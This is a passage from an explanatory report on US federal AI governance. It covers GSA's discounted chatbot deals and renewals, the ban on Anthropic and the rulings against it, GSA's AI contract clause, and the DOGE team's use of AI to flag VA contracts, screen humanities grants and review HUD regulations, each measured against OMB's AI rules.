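| Google (Gemini) | $0.47 per agency for a year | Extended twice, now to 28 February 2027 |
| xAI (Grok) | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Original offer due to end in March 2027 |

The argument for the offers is that they let agencies try a new technology before committing to a long purchase. The offers also helped chatbots spread through most of the large agencies in 2025. GSA estimates the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees with access to the tools. The true saving is probably much smaller, because it is doubtful that agencies would otherwise have bought subscriptions for nearly that many people.

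Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, thinks agencies will end up paying more than the low price suggests. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, she argues that the deals may not tie an agency to a product technically, but that people build up projects and habits in one tool and don't want to switch. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, already warns about companies that bid below cost and recover the money later. In a March 2026 paper, Tillipman told agencies to secure terms while they could, because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal."

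The renewals so far have better terms than that. OpenAI's new agreement started on 1 October and lasts 27 months, with no minimum order and no access fee. Anthropic extended its old offer by a month and then, on 27 October, agreed to a 40% discount, also with no minimum purchase. An agency can leave either company without owing anything further. Having several competing suppliers presumably helped GSA negotiate these terms.

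Both companies now charge by the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so an agency's bill depends on how much its employees use the tool. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites warnings from two analyst firms. Gartner says such costs are hard to predict, and Forrester says a few heavy users can run up much of the bill. An agency that spent a year encouraging everyone to use a $1 chatbot may now have to limit its use. If it does, some staff will turn to tools their agency hasn't approved, as 27% of government professionals in a Thomson Reuters survey said they already do.

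Google's $0.47 price for Gemini ran out on 15 November, and Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the company had extended it to the end of February. According to a reseller's page for the offer, customers must then renew at a per-user price. The Center for Procurement Advocacy, whose members include Google Cloud and Microsoft, has called for a public list of the discounted offers with their expiry dates and expected price rises, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026).

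GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform that it opened in August 2025 so that agencies could try models from several companies in one place. It grew out of GSAi, a chatbot for GSA's own staff. USAi was free until around the start of September 2026, when GSA began charging for it (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). An official told FedScoop that GSA aims to pass on the OneGov savings and to handle acquisition and testing (*What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, 2026). Offering many models on one platform is a fairly good remedy for the habits Tillipman worries about. But GSA's testing can't replace an agency's own, since M-25-21 requires tests against the outcomes expected in a particular use.

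### The order to stop using Anthropic

Agencies soon lost a supplier in a dispute over how its product could be used. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February Trump ordered every federal agency, including civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute, to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

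Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California suspended the measures in March and struck them down on 27 August. Lin called them "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026) and found that the administration had punished the company for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). The Pentagon can still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). The government may therefore reject a vendor's terms, but it may not punish the vendor across all its other business for offering them.

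The Pentagon has had more success in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which backed its decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, so the defense dispute may still affect companies that also work for civilian agencies. The litigation was continuing in late October. But the ban is over for the civilian agencies, and GSA's October agreement puts Claude back on ordinary commercial terms.

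The episode makes a stronger case for portability than anything in the pricing debate. An agency that had built a service around Claude had to replace Claude on the president's order, through no fault of its own or the product's. M-25-22's terms on moving data and models, meant for agencies that want to leave a vendor, are just as useful to agencies that are forced to.

### GSA's contract clause

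On 6 March 2026, about a week after the order against Anthropic, GSA published a draft AI clause for the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA gave industry two weeks to comment, according to JD Supra (2026), and later extended the deadline to 3 April. The draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". This licence was close to what the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic, and the clause would have routinely applied it to civilian purchases.

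GSA published a much-changed second draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that GSA had dropped the broad licence, added protection for trade secrets, and allowed contractors to correct a breach before losing the contract. The new draft focused on protecting government data in large language models.

GSA received more than 75 comments on its revised AI clause over the summer, many of them hostile. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, described a disagreement about who should be responsible for a model that one company publishes and another sells. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected from the publisher's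 side that a company releasing an open model may never see any government data, and so cannot sensibly promise to protect it.

Nvidia largely got what it wanted. In the final version, issued at the end of September, the duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA has not given a date for formal rulemaking, which will include another round of comments.

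Several terms would help an agency carry out the minimum practices. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the outputs less accurate (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can run its own automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time. Contractors must also report a material breach of the clause within 72 hours. If a vendor's standard terms of service conflict with the clause, the clause takes precedence.

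But the clause, like M-26-04, covers only language models. It doesn't cover facial recognition, models that analyze medical scans or most older risk-scoring software, which include some of the uses that worry people most. For those, an agency has only the contract terms it can negotiate under M-25-22.

GSA also removed most of the "unbiased AI" language. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and the clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Tillipman welcomed the changes and said they reflected how unworkable the requirement had been. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less relieved because the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content," a term nobody has defined. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy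 and Technology thought that officials could still pressure a vendor, but that the shorter text gave them less basis for doing so. That seems right, because a vendor can document reasonable efforts at accuracy but could never have proved that its model was neutral.

The treatment of open models may change again. GSA exempts fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, from the clause's passed-down foreign-control requirements. Models with only published weights are not exempt. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from all federal contract work.

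## How DOGE used AI tools and whether the OMB rules applied

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, as a White House unit and not a department. The order renamed an existing technology office the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary cost-cutting organization under it, due to end on 4 July 2026. Agency heads had to host a DOGE team and give DOGE access to their agencies' unclassified records and IT systems. In February, another order gave agencies 30 days to work with their DOGE teams to review their contracts and grants.

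Elon Musk ran DOGE in practice until May 2025. That November, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body.

DOGE had no exemption from OMB's AI rules. Both memos cover the Executive Office of the President, which DOGE was part of, and the agencies where its teams worked. But OMB assigns duties to each agency separately, and DOGE's staff often belonged to several agencies at once. The two men who cut humanities grants, for example, were GSA appointees who worked for a White House unit and did that work at a third agency, so it is unclear which chief AI officer should have checked their tools.

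Some reported uses are thinly documented. GSA launched its staff chatbot, GSAi, in March 2025, and Wired reported that DOGE was behind the rollout. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2025 that DOGE was analyzing government data with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, and had urged Homeland Security staff to use it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed any particular product. NBC News reported a plan to have a language model assess federal employees' replies to an email asking about their week's work, but Musk said the email was only meant to check whether staff would reply. Three other uses are much better documented.

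### The "munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined DOGE's team at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on 17 March 2025. By the next day he had written a script to find contracts the VA could cancel, which he labelled "munchable". ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts, who all thought the script was flawed.

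The script sent an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's total value, then classified the contract as munchable or not in a second pass. Lavingia instructed the model to spare direct patient care and to flag "soft services", diversity programs and work that VA staff could do themselves. His prompt did not include an explanation of how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires.

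The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in public databases. It flagged internet service for VA offices as too remote from patient care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, because it had extracted no information from the contract and treated it as administrative by default. ProPublica also found that DOGE had refined the prompt only to correct cases where the model flagged too few contracts.

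Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone just follow the script's output. He gave the list to VA employees. He said they corrected the errors in contract values and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". The VA also said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen cancellations from the list, which suggests the VA did not simply cancel every contract the model flagged. The confirmed cancellations included a contract to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research.

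The quality of the review is harder to judge. Before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only a few hours, and at most 255 characters, to defend a contract. Many told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had disclosed.

M-24-10 was in force at the time, and its minimum practices had been due since December 2024. The script was clearly AI under the memo, but cancelling contracts was not on OMB's list of uses presumed to affect safety or rights, and losing a contract doesn't usually affect the rights the memo protects. Some of these contracts did matter for safety, though. If the VA had cancelled maintenance of the ceiling lifts mainly because of the model's output, the script would have met the definition of safety-impacting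 AI. The VA says its own staff made those judgments, which outsiders can't verify.

So most of this case falls into a gap in the rules. But M-24-10 also required agencies to review every current or planned use of AI against its definitions, whether or not the use was on the memo's list. Lavingia had a working version of the tool by his second day and spent his first week running contracts through it, which left little time for such a review. No review, impact assessment or waiver is publicly known. If the VA skipped the review, it breached the memo, even if its staff handled the tool's list of contracts carefully.

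### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In early April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and the case produced the most detailed public account of a DOGE team using AI. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a ruling by a federal district judge in New York, reconstructs how DOGE cancelled the grants from emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

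NEH staff first rated grants from the Biden years as having high, medium, low or no involvement with diversity, "gender ideology" or environmental justice. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE then looked for more grants to cut. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

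Fox next turned to grants that NEH staff had rated as having no involvement. He pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion]?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

"Relate at all" is a very low threshold, and ChatGPT answered yes for a project on recovering ancient Jewish texts, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitize old books with movable flaps, and its stated reason was that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

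Fox merged these answers with the NEH ratings and gave the lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, without telling him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. McDonald asked DOGE to spare grants where the explanation showed no connection to DEI, but added that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from addresses outside NEH.

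The government argued in court that McDonald had made the final decision. It also suggested that ChatGPT had made the DEI determinations, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. These arguments are hard to reconcile, and McMahon accepted neither. She found that DOGE had made the decisions without authority from Congress, and wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government’s chosen instrument", as quoted in Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*. In May 2026 she held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. She ordered the government to rescind the termination letters, but not to pay the grants immediately.

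None of this depended on OMB's memo, which gives the public no enforceable rights, though M-24-10 was in force when Fox drew up the lists. Grants are not among the uses presumed to be rights-impacting, but the memo's definition also covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization that significantly affects freedom of speech. McMahon found a First Amendment violation, so whether the memo's safeguards applied depends on whether ChatGPT's output was a principal basis for the cancellations.

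ChatGPT's output was arguably not a principal basis for the cancellations. DOGE cancelled nearly every grant from the Biden years, and an NEH official testified that Fox and Cavanaugh also wanted to cut grants that merely didn't fit the new administration's priorities. If they would have cancelled a grant anyway, ChatGPT's answer was only a pretext. But where NEH's own staff had found no connection to DEI, ChatGPT's "yes" could be the only stated reason for treating the grant as DEI, so the output was probably a principal basis for cancelling those grants.

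In that case M-24-10 required an impact assessment, testing and notice to the people affected. McMahon's account of the process mentions no assessment, testing or waiver, and the termination letter she quotes does not mention AI. This is the strongest case for a breach of the minimum practices. But Fox's keyword searches did not count as AI under the memo, so he could have used them to draw up an equally careless list without triggering any of the safeguards.

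### A tool for repealing regulations

DOGE also wanted to use AI to repeal regulations. In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation on a tool that would analyze about 200,000 federal regulations, with the aim of eliminating half of them by January 2026. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the tool had already been used at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) for decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks. E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* reported that the White House said it was exploring "all options" for cutting rules.

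The version pitched to HUD was called SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate who was on leave from his undergraduate degree. HUD records released under freedom of information law, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), explain how it was meant to work:

1. The software gives a language model each section of a regulation, along with the statutes that authorize it.
2. The model checks the section against nine criteria. Some are legal, such as whether the section has a clear basis in the statute. Others are policy judgments, such as whether its costs to private parties appear to outweigh the public benefits.
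3. The model fills in a spreadsheet, marking which sections the law requires and which sections or clauses to delete.
4. HUD's policy staff agree or disagree with each recommendation, and lawyers review the result.
5. The software drafts the repeal, sorts the public's comments by argument and drafts the final rule, with staff editing at each stage.

DOGE told HUD that its staff would control every decision, but the instructions make deletion "the default case". An employee who wants to keep a section the tool recommends deleting should write three or four sentences explaining why, while one sentence is enough to delete a section the tool recommends keeping. An employee who agrees with a recommended deletion doesn't have to explain it.

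M-25-21 had replaced M-24-10 by then, and it covers the tool because its exclusion for regulatory work applies only to rules about other people's AI. Repealing regulations is not a presumed high-impact use, but it could still meet the definition. For example, repealing HUD's ban on sex discrimination in mortgage assistance would affect access to housing. M-24-10's rights-impacting category covered only decisions about a specific individual or entity, so it would probably not have applied to a general repeal.

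Whether the output would be a principal basis depends on how HUD's staff use the spreadsheet. By Kupor's reasoning about hiring, it would be if they click "agree" and let the software draft the justification. Lawyers, White House reviewers and public comment can still stop a bad repeal, but only after the AI has shaped the proposal and drafted its justification.

In any case, HUD was not in breach of the minimum practices in the summer of 2025, because the deadline was April 2026. It is unclear whether the tool led to the repeal of any rule. HUD did not answer questions about whether it had deployed the tool, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*.

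### Missing from the inventories

FedScoop found that HUD's inventory of AI uses does not list SweetREX. This omission is more likely to have breached the OMB rules than any lack of safeguards, because agencies must list a tool whether or not it is high-impact or fully deployed. If HUD employees used SweetREX on close to 1,083 sections, it belonged in the inventory.

The problem is wider than HUD. Brookings cautions that the inventories "do not account for any efforts to leverage AI deployed through DOGE". The government's own figures therefore omit some of the most disputed uses of AI in 2025.

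Agencies could have disclosed DOGE's tools as they do other AI. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, uses two tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders on diversity. They serve a similar purpose to Fox's ChatGPT prompt, and the department listed both tools in its 2025 inventory, FedScoop reported. An inventory entry lets grantees know that a tool exists, though it doesn't show that the tool is accurate or that its use is lawful. The humanities grantees had to sue to find out about the use of ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and produced the rest only after McMahon ordered it to.
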